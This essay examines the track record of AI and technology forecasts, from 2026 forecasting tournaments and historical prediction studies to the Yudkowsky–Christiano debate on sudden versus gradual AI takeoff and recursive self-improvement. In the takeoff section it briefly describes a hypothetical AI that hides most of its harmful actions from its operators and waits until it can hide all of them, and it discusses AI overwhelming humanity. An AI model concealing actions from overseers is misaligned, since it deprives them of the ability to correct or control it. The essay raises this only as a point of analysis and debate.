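AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting ordinary news events. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that they would overtake its general community by April and its paid professional forecasters by mid-2027. In its spring tournament, Metaculus compared a team of the best AI systems with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions. The AI team scored −1.25, where zero means a tie, with a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37. The score in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, was −20.03. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every AI system.

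On September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reported. The forecaster who writes Telling the Future works with an AI forecasting company. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he considers such tournaments closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons. He now thinks AI systems are close to human performance, which he doubted a year earlier. He thinks their main advantage is that they can do a week of human research in half an hour and look up a base rate for almost every part of a question.

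Results on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, are similar, but their meaning is more disputed. In July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all date from a single exercise in 2024, so the models have kept improving while the human forecasts have not been updated. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

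Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the list in August had done worse than the price they were given. None, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably done better after allowing for the number of comparisons. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore take little more than copying the market price.

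The tournament results don't contradict CUSP. The tournament systems search the news, and many combine several models, while the CUSP models mostly answered from memory. The questions also require different skills. A tournament question might be whether Tesla will deliver a certain number of cars this quarter, while a CUSP question might be how an unpublished experiment turned out.

Neither kind of test shows that AI can forecast rare jumps. The spring tournament's questions all resolved within about five months, and on most such questions, expecting little change improves a forecaster's score. Metaculus instructs its own AI systems to "put extra weight on the status quo outcome." That is good advice for a tournament, but it could make a system slow to expect a breakthrough.

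Astral Codex Ten says that top AI forecasters, like top human ones, have underestimated AI progress every year. Its latest example is a forecast from the summer of 2026, which gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

Estimating how a breakthrough would change a timeline requires a conditional forecast, such as when AI would reach a given level if someone found a much cheaper way to train it. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Staff there also said that telling a system to assume fast AI progress doesn't solve the problem, because the system raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow from the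 assumption.

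## How past technology forecasts turned out

Most of the AI forecasts that researchers have scored looked only a few years ahead. To assess longer forecasts, researchers have checked the predictions in old books and reports. In the larger studies, between a third and a half of the predictions came true. The share depends heavily on which predictions the researchers chose and how strictly they scored them.

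### Predictions made between 1890 and 1967

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Technical experts did at most slightly better than others, and expertise in the particular field made no difference. People predicted new technologies more accurately than they predicted their effects.

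Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay the same. This is surprising, since forecasters in tournaments usually do well by expecting little change. Perhaps people rarely predict that something will stay the same unless it already seems likely to change.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright evaluated the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), eight experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that came true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% passed. The best-rated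 forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes, while human hibernation was among the worst.

About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50%. Albright asks whether Moore's law made computing more predictable. That seems plausible, because forecasters can extend a steady trend, but they still have to work out what it implies. Dan Luu, a programmer who has checked the records of well-known futurists, gives the example of Patrick Dixon. In 1998 Dixon correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005.

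Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance, but rejected this reading because of their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They would accept even-money bets on those, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one mean a probability of 83%, so they presumably gave everything on the main list a higher probability than that. Someone who assigns a 90% probability to each of 100 events, of which 45 happen, gets a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

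### Does the forecasting method matter?

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than others, which the researchers could not explain. Wrong dates were as likely to be too early as too late.

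One of the researchers, Mullins, then repeated the exercise for forecasts of at least ten years. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and was able to check 435 of them. The forecasts covered technology, the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

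About 35% of the forecasts succeeded, and 37% of those about technology. These are the results for the five methods with reasonably large samples, after Mullins excluded a few extreme cases:

| Method | Forecasts | Happened on time | Happened at a known date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend with numbers | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Extending a trend without numbers | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
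| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 33% |

Fye and colleagues concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In the later sample, experts were worst at both. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report and included such things as "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, while many of the numerical trends came from United Nations tables of urban population. The difference in accuracy is therefore probably due in part to what was being forecast, not just the method used.

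Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. The experts did worse than that, while the other four methods beat it by about three standard errors or more. Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, but she tested whether each was worse than guessing, and failing to show that a method is worse is not evidence that it is better. The 21% benchmark may be too hard on the experts, because it assumes that every event would happen within a 59-year window. A random guess would do worse on events that might never happen.

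Like Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that forecasters were too early about as often as too late. This result is misleading for anyone interested in breakthroughs, because only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the analysis had a known date for the event. A breakthrough predicted for 1985 that still hasn't happened has no known timing error, so the calculation leaves it out. Including such cases would have shifted the errors toward predictions that were too early.

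She also found almost the same success rate for forecasts of ten years, 11–20 years and more than 20 years. But she allowed more error on longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast had to be within three years of the right date, while a 30-year forecast could miss by nine. The success rates could therefore be similar even if errors grew in proportion to the length of the forecast.

### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

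The inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for his view that technological progress is accelerating, has made hundreds of dated predictions. He has claimed that 86% of them were accurate, counting 115 of 147 as entirely correct and another 12 as essentially correct, meaning off by a year or two.

Other people have given Kurzweil much lower scores. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong split the predictions about 2009 from a 1999 book by Kurzweil into 172 statements, which volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group of volunteers, recruited through another site, rated them more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019* explains the exercise to volunteers, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results. Luu scored a list from Wikipedia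 that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited to support the 86% figure.

| Who scored | Predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions since the 1990s | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | Predictions about 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 about 2019 | 24% | 67% |
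| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia's list | 7% | 93% |

Armstrong's two projects are the most informative to compare, because the predictions come from the same book and the volunteers used the same scale. Kurzweil did much worse at 20 years than at ten. Several of his worst misses were about virtual reality. His predictions for 2019 should score well in 2029 if he was simply a decade early, but not until 2039 if progress is half as fast as he expected.

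Luu thinks even the 24% is too generous, because half of it consists of predictions that volunteers called only weakly true. He also objects to adding up the votes. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 rounded to "true." But averaging pulls ratings toward the middle of the scale, so it also reduces the share of "false" results. About 52% of the votes were for "false," yet only 32 predictions, or 30%, had an average that rounded to "false." Most of the volunteers rated every statement, so the vote totals are a reasonable summary of their opinions, though they don't show how many predictions a clear majority considered true.

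Scores of this kind also depend on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. These were two separate predictions on Armstrong's list. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50% on the passage even though its only interesting claim was wrong.

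The Kurzweil predictions that Luu marked correct tended to be cautious. Kurzweil was right, for example, that cochlear implants would be in widespread use by 2019, but their use had already been growing slowly for years. His success with such predictions is no reason to trust his bolder ones.

### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Holden Karnofsky, former co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that past futurists did well enough for people to take long-range AI forecasts seriously. At his request, the research group Arb scored nonfiction predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the predictions Karnofsky looked at, which reached at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, wrote that the three "weren't great, but weren't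 terrible either."

Luu reached a much harsher conclusion about a different group. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found only three who had made enough precise predictions for him to calculate an accuracy rate. Dixon scored 10%, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring rules. Arb had a middle category for ambiguous predictions and near misses, which Karnofsky left out of his percentages. Luu left out ambiguous predictions but counted near misses as misses. If a writer has 40 hits, 40 misses and 20 near misses, Karnofsky's rule gives 50% and Luu's gives 40%. Luu also refused to score statements that something "may well" happen, since no outcome could prove them wrong. Arb marked some of these statements as correct.

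A forecaster's score can depend heavily on how strictly the predictions are judged. In 2004 the programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years of computing. Luu gives him 4.5 out of 9 for the predictions as written, but between 7 and 8 if he gets credit for being roughly right about the direction of events.

The choice of people explains much of the remaining difference between Luu's and Karnofsky's results. Luu says that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would score substantially lower under his rules, but still well above the futurists he assessed. Neither he nor Karnofsky seems to have chosen people for their forecasting records. But the Wikipedia list Luu used may favor people who became famous for bold claims, whereas the science-fiction writers were famous for their stories.

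Luu thinks the better forecasters knew their subjects in detail. He praises internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, in which Bill Gates and others foresaw that the web browser would become more important than any operating system. This seems to contradict Wise's finding that expertise hardly mattered, but Luu's evidence is weaker. He picked these examples from memory after finding no forecaster with a good record on the Wikipedia list, and he acknowledges that this may have biased his selection. Knowledge also didn't prevent Steve Ballmer, a later head of Microsoft, from wrongly predicting that the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share.

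Karnofsky also argues that today's AI forecasters put far more work into their estimates than the science-fiction writers did, and that they state probabilities. Luu replies that a probability is no better than the assumptions behind it. He cites a report Karnofsky relies on that estimates when AI could transform society. Its probability ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes, and Luu says the forecasters had little basis for their assumption about future computing prices. This is a good reason to distrust a precise date, but even the lowest figure is about a one-in-three chance, so Karnofsky's case for taking the possibility seriously still holds if the rest of the model is sound.

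The recent record of AI forecasts supports Karnofsky's argument more than the science-fiction writers' record does. Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, whereas Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were too optimistic. A forecaster who pushed every date back because of Kurzweil's record would have done worse on most of the recent AI questions.

### Why old forecasts are a poor guide

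Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, commissioned Mullins's study to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts, but was disappointed. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains why and applies the same reasons to earlier studies, including those by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti, whose 2018 study assessed forecasts of military technology.

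Many forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 doesn't define "reliable." By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 prediction that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Another 1964 prediction was that the military would be using a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Mullins's team suspected that they had misunderstood it, because the bazooka had been in use since 1942.

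Few old forecasts come with probabilities, so we usually can't tell how well calibrated the forecaster was. Someone whose predictions come true half the time was well calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each 90%. Kahn and Wiener are an exception only because Muehlhauser could infer their probabilities from their remarks about betting.

Studies of past forecasts also usually don't measure how difficult the predictions were, so anyone could score well by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion. A better test would compare the forecasters with a simple rule, such as extending the existing trend, or with a poll of educated people from the same year. Arb's scorers tried to account for difficulty by grading each prediction from "already generally known" to "prescient," but they had to do this decades later, when successful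 predictions may look more obvious than they were.

Open Philanthropy adds that most of the old forecasters had no reason to expect anyone to check their work, so they had little incentive to be accurate. Nobody assigned forecasting methods at random, so a difference like the one between Mullins's experts and trend extrapolators may have nothing to do with the method.

A few forecasters have tried to keep better records of their predictions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, to counter what he saw as unrealistic expectations of technologies such as driverless trucks. In *predictions scorecard 2020 january 01*, Brooks (2020) repeats his promise to review them every year for 32 years. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, Spicer (2025) reports promising early results from automating parts of Arb's method, which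 could make it practical to score many more people's predictions.

### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

None of these studies reports a separate score for sudden breakthroughs. To judge how well people predict them, a forecaster needs to know both what share of actual breakthroughs people predicted and what share of predicted breakthroughs happened, because either figure alone can easily mislead.

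Here are eight dated predictions of dramatic advances. Most come from Luu's survey. The hibernation forecast is from Kahn and Wiener's list, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the one by the historian Henry Adams.

| Forecaster | Predicted advance | Due by | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Progress so fast that its graph is "a straight line to infinity" | 2025 | No |
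| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Human hibernation for months or years | 2000 | No |
| Alvin Toffler, 1970 | Human colonies in the ocean | 2000 | No |
| Gerard O'Neill, 1981 | Many colonies in space | About 2010 | No |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | A computer beats the best human at chess | 2000 | Yes, in 1997 |
| Kaku, 1997 | Microprocessors become obsolete | 2020 | No |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Computers use carbon nanotubes instead of silicon | 2019 | No |
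| Kurzweil, 2001 | Remaining life expectancy grows by over a year per year | 2011 | No |

The one successful forecast was about chess, where AI Impacts found no discontinuity, or sudden jump, in progress. A forecaster can end up predicting a jump by exaggerating a trend, as Kurzweil did with life expectancy. He said it was already growing by almost half a year per year, so the rate only had to double to reach one year per year. Luu puts the actual rate at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, so it would have to rise three- to fivefold.

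The historical record can also be searched in the other direction, starting with jumps that did happen. Five of the ten events on AI Impacts' list have come up here in enough detail for a rough judgment:

| Actual jump | Did people publicly expect it? |
|---|---|
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Yes. Cyrus Field was trying to lay the cable. |
| Nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Yes. A newspaper had offered a prize, and several teams were competing. |
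| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Apparently not. The project was secret. |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Unclear. Grace names nobody who foresaw it. |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | No. Physicists thought theory ruled it out. |

By this count, people expected two of the five jumps, a success rate of 40%. Adding those two to the eight predictions in the other table makes ten predicted advances. Three of the ten happened, two of them as jumps, so the success rate as a share of predictions is 20%. Both rates come from the same small set of cases.

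Neither figure estimates how well people predict breakthroughs in general. Luu and Muehlhauser mention most of the failed predictions because they failed, and AI Impacts chose its cases knowing that they might be jumps. A thorough search of newspapers and fiction from before 1945 might well turn up predictions of nuclear weapons. But nobody has counted the entrepreneurs who promised a jump, as Field did, and never delivered one.

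Field and the aviators also had shorter time horizons. They hoped to finish their projects within a few years, while most of the futurists were predicting one to several decades ahead. A public attempt with money behind it may be a better sign of a jump than a long-range prediction, but five cases are too few to establish that.

Kahn and Wiener's list is a fairer test for false alarms because they fixed all 100 predictions before anyone knew the results. It is much less useful for measuring missed breakthroughs because AI Impacts' sample contains only one large robust jump between 1967 and 2000, the ceramic superconductor, to check it against. The list also includes many gradual improvements.

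Still, more than half of the innovations that these two prominent futurists called very likely within 33 years did not arrive in that time. A starting estimate of 50% would be generous for a similar claim today about a field without a steady trend, if no stronger evidence supports it.

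## Could AI progress itself jump ahead of forecast?

AI forecasters have a trend to extend, which Kahn and Wiener lacked when they predicted human hibernation. Forecasts that extend it will be badly wrong only if an advance is much larger than usual or advances start arriving much faster.

AI researchers debate these possibilities in terms of "takeoff," the period in which AI would go from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects takeoff to be sudden. The economist Robin Hanson argued against him in a long debate in 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has since become the main defender of gradual progress.

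### The case for a jump

Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), expects a jump to come from a new learning method. He doubts that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will ever far exceed human intelligence. He thinks a method that learns more like the brain will, with much less computing power. In his view, most of the work is in getting such a method to do anything useful at all. Until then, its results would look unimpressive, and benchmark trends would give no warning.

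*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result in the first stage of training to a third each year. At that rate, a method that needed one-ninth of the computing power would equal two years of progress, and a ten-year jump would require a reduction of about 59,000 times. The paper also cites an estimate of a tenfold yearly reduction for the whole training process, at which rate the ninefold improvement would equal just under one year. Byrnes's method could therefore be a remarkable discovery and still fall far short of a ten-year discontinuity, though this comparison ignores anything it could do that LLMs can't do with any amount of computing power.

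A jump could also come from adding a missing component that lets existing abilities work together. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this, with Yudkowsky answering Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Yudkowsky supposes that chimpanzees already have perception, concepts, memories of events and practical skills, and that humans added something like reflection. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the technology in a human brain but much less than 10% of the effect on the world. If AI lacks one such component, whoever adds it could make the system a hundred times larger by buying more chips, which evolution couldn't do with a brain.

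AI might also speed up the research that produces better AI. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms. Suppose a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons. If each generation is 0.999 times as large as the one before, fewer than one neutron will remain, on average, after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, there will be about 22 million. A small technical improvement can therefore have an enormous effect if it pushes the factor above 1.

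### Why worse versions might come first

Christiano argues that someone can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds the best one. He expects a slightly worse AI to be almost as useful, and many companies to invest heavily once they see what is coming. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have spent half as much six months earlier to train an AI that could transform the economy, and made huge profits in the meantime. The most powerful AI would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed a great deal.

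He thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is weak because evolution never selected them for doing science or building machines. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. AI Impacts adds in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that humans may owe much of their success to language and sharing ideas rather than to much greater individual intelligence.

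The same review covers eleven arguments for a jump. AI Impacts found none of them convincing but considers the question open. One argument is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm that somebody will discover all at once. But people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare. Another is that a developer could run thousands of copies of a new AI immediately. Copying can make an existing jump bigger but doesn't create one. Any software can be copied this way, and a new audio player doesn't cause a jump because it replaces players that were only slightly worse.

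AI Impacts also considers thresholds, where a small technical gain brings a large reward. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 meters per second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money, because the better guns would cost so much more. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since explosive power jumped per unit of weight but not per dollar.

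This argument works only if people know roughly where the threshold is. The gun manufacturers in the example know this, as did the aviators who wanted to cross the Atlantic. But investors can't bid up the cost of a learning method that nobody yet recognizes as promising. Yudkowsky also describes a threshold that investment wouldn't smooth out. An AI that could hide 95% of its harmful actions from its operators would have good reason to wait, and reason to act once it could hide all of them.

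Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions of a technology usually come first, but denies that they give much warning. The first nuclear reactor, for example, could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. He also argues that Christiano has explained why AI might develop differently from the human brain, but not why it should develop smoothly. During evolution, a small change to an ape's brain opened up a huge range of abilities, so such changes are possible. His earlier report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the growth of the human brain as evidence that returns to brain size were increasing, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved.

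Neither man can measure the gap between the worse version and the better one. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that developers could lengthen it by combining Byrnes's method with existing LLMs and training it to imitate people, which would give them useful intermediate systems. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, suggests that AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, so it may share a great deal with today's systems. That would make intermediate versions easier to build, but it would also let a new method use the chips and data companies already have, so progress could be very fast once someone showed that the method worked.

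The essay lists modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024) among the discoveries that led to current LLMs. These arrived roughly every five years, so another discovery of this size by 2030 would be fairly normal and no reason to depart from the trend.

### Christiano's test and its weaknesses

Christiano proposed that takeoff counts as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. At the current rate of roughly 3%, doubling takes more than 20 years.

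Yudkowsky predicts that economic growth will stay on trend until AI suddenly overwhelms humanity. He argues that regulation and slow adoption will keep AI's effects out of the economic statistics. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for instance, wouldn't help much, because most of the delay comes after the design.

Gradual AI progress could also fail the test, as a discussion of *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows. Suppose total output is the sum of what humans produce and what AI produces. Human output stays at 1, and AI output multiplies by *g* every year. If AI output is *a* at the start of a year, total output doubles during that year when

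1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), or *a* = 1 / (*g* − 2)

The table shows how much the economy would already have grown when the first one-year doubling began.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the doubling starts, relative to human output | Growth of the economy over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 100% | 98% |
| 5-fold | 33% | 33% |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At threefold growth, a little growth in human output completes the four-year doubling, so takeoff barely counts as gradual. At tenfold growth it counts as sudden, even though AI output has been growing at a steady exponential rate for years. The test therefore measures how suddenly the economy changes, and a forecaster could fail it without missing any jump in AI.

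AI Impacts also looked for cases in which the economy doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It placed one likely case between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, a period for which estimates of output are very uncertain. World output has recently had neither kind of doubling, so the test does not yet provide evidence for either side.

### AlexNet, chess and a bet on mathematics

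AlexNet, a neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, is a popular example of a sudden advance in AI. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 25.8% for the 2011 winner and 28.2% for the 2010 winner. AlexNet was about 3.4 years ahead of a linear trend and 4.9 years ahead of an exponential one, according to AI Impacts' method for measuring jumps. But two earlier contests are too few to establish a reliable trend. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point lower, the linear figure would have been less than two years.

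Chess programs have a much longer record. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more, but its review mentions one of a little over five years in 2007. That is small compared with the jumps in bridges and explosives, but a five-year jump would still move a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher from 2032 to 2027.

Yudkowsky considers AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, a better example. It used mostly familiar techniques but, he says, broke the trend in Go performance. AI Impacts didn't investigate a similar claim about AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, which learned several games. AI Impacts said that a confirmed jump on a measure people had been trying to improve would make it expect more jumps around AGI.

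The two sides eventually found one clear disagreement to bet on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model followed the contestants' time limits, had no tools or internet access, and used a method that was not specific to mathematics. Christiano later confirmed that the prediction had come true.

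Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability, so the result favors him by odds of 2 to 1. Christiano wrote beforehand that it might raise his own probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, a similar update of 2.3 to 1. He also warned that the bet was weak evidence about crowded, profitable fields, because companies had invested little in proving theorems. Both men had spent only a few hours on their estimates, and many deep-learning researchers would have given a higher probability than either without sharing Yudkowsky's views on takeoff. The result is modest evidence that AI progress can surprise a careful gradualist, but it doesn't show that one missing component caused the surprise.

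### Emergent abilities

Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score a test. Suppose a problem has ten steps, an AI has the same chance of getting each one right, and it gets credit only if all ten are right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The AI improves by about the same amount in each row, but someone who saw only the right-hand column would think it had been useless for a long time and then suddenly learned to solve the problem.

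*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. It lists many tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones did much better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) reports that on one large collection of tests, more than 92% of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one of which requires the answer to match the correct text exactly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual.

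Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text during training. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction passed a certain threshold, and then they began to improve. This happened even when the scoring gave credit for small improvements.

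An all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters. A company can't hand over a ten-step job to an AI that finishes it 3% of the time, even if it gets 70% of the individual steps right. The jump in the score is therefore real for users, but a forecaster can still see it coming by tracking accuracy on individual steps, much as someone in 1910 could have tracked the range of airplanes.

### Three measurements from 2026

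In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best-scoring leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On September 3, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

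Over roughly the same period, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was ahead of its earlier trend. Yet Epoch AI's broad capabilities index kept rising at a steady rate of about 14 points a year.

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores looks less sudden when the scores are converted into odds. A score of 0.50% means odds of 1 to 199, and 62.7% means odds of about 1.7 to 1. The odds rose 86-fold between March and late July, then almost fourfold in the next six weeks, roughly tripling each month in both periods. In the equation Ho and colleagues used to combine benchmarks, a steady rise in capability makes the odds grow by a constant factor like this. Three scores from two companies' models are too few to establish a trend, but they don't show progress suddenly speeding up after March.

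This could explain the whole gain only if the benchmark were unusually sensitive. Epoch's index would have risen about six points between March and September, so each point would have to multiply the odds of success on ARC-AGI-3 by about 2.5. Perhaps developers improved their models faster on tasks like these than on others, especially once the test was public. Nobody can say how many years of progress the gain represents, because the test had no earlier trend.

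Astra's other score is better evidence for Yudkowsky's missing component. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the information available to the model. Going from 62.7% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by almost 600, compared with a factor of about 330 for the improvement since March. So on this test, changing the software around a model made more difference than half a year of better models. But odds are very sensitive to small changes near 100%, and the same software may not help much elsewhere.

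Rapid progress in one area can easily go unnoticed in a broad index. Suppose the index were a simple average of ten areas, each improving by 14 points a year. If progress in cyberattacks doubled to 28 points a year, the average would rise by 15.4 points a year instead of 14, and a forecaster would struggle to distinguish that change from noise. All three measurements can therefore be correct. Extending the index's trend would have predicted general progress well, but someone using it to decide when to prepare for AI cyberattacks would have prepared too late.

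Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of unevenness. AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can easily check the result, including programming, parts of mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. They call this a narrow acceleration, and it may not speed up work in the wider economy that is harder to check. The results of cyberattacks are often easy to check too, since the attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked.

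### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI Impacts was unconvinced by the argument that AI would rapidly improve itself, because feedback loops are common and rarely become dominant. It said that a quantitative model based on current data could change its mind. A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR built such a model.

They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more researchers or computing power. Whether this happens depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In the basic model, the condition is

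*ε*₁ + *ε*₂*ε*₃ > 1

Here *ε*₁ measures how existing algorithms affect the rate at which researchers find improvements. It can be low if researchers have already found the easy ideas. *ε*₂ measures how much more capable AI raises that rate, and *ε*₃ measures how much better algorithms raise AI capability. With made-up values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.8, and progress gradually slows unless companies add more people or chips. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *ε*₂ rises to 0.8, the total is 1.04, and progress accelerates even without them.

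Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop sustains itself if each additional point on Epoch's capability index raises the productivity of AI research and development by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers imply that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. If the index rises 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point more than triples productivity in a year. That would still be too little to sustain the loop, because each further improvement also becomes harder to find.

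The 9% figure is a rough calculation, and engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, so their result doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They also left out slower economic feedback loops, in which better AI earns more revenue to pay for more chips. But human judgment or a shortage of computing power for experiments could become a bottleneck. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

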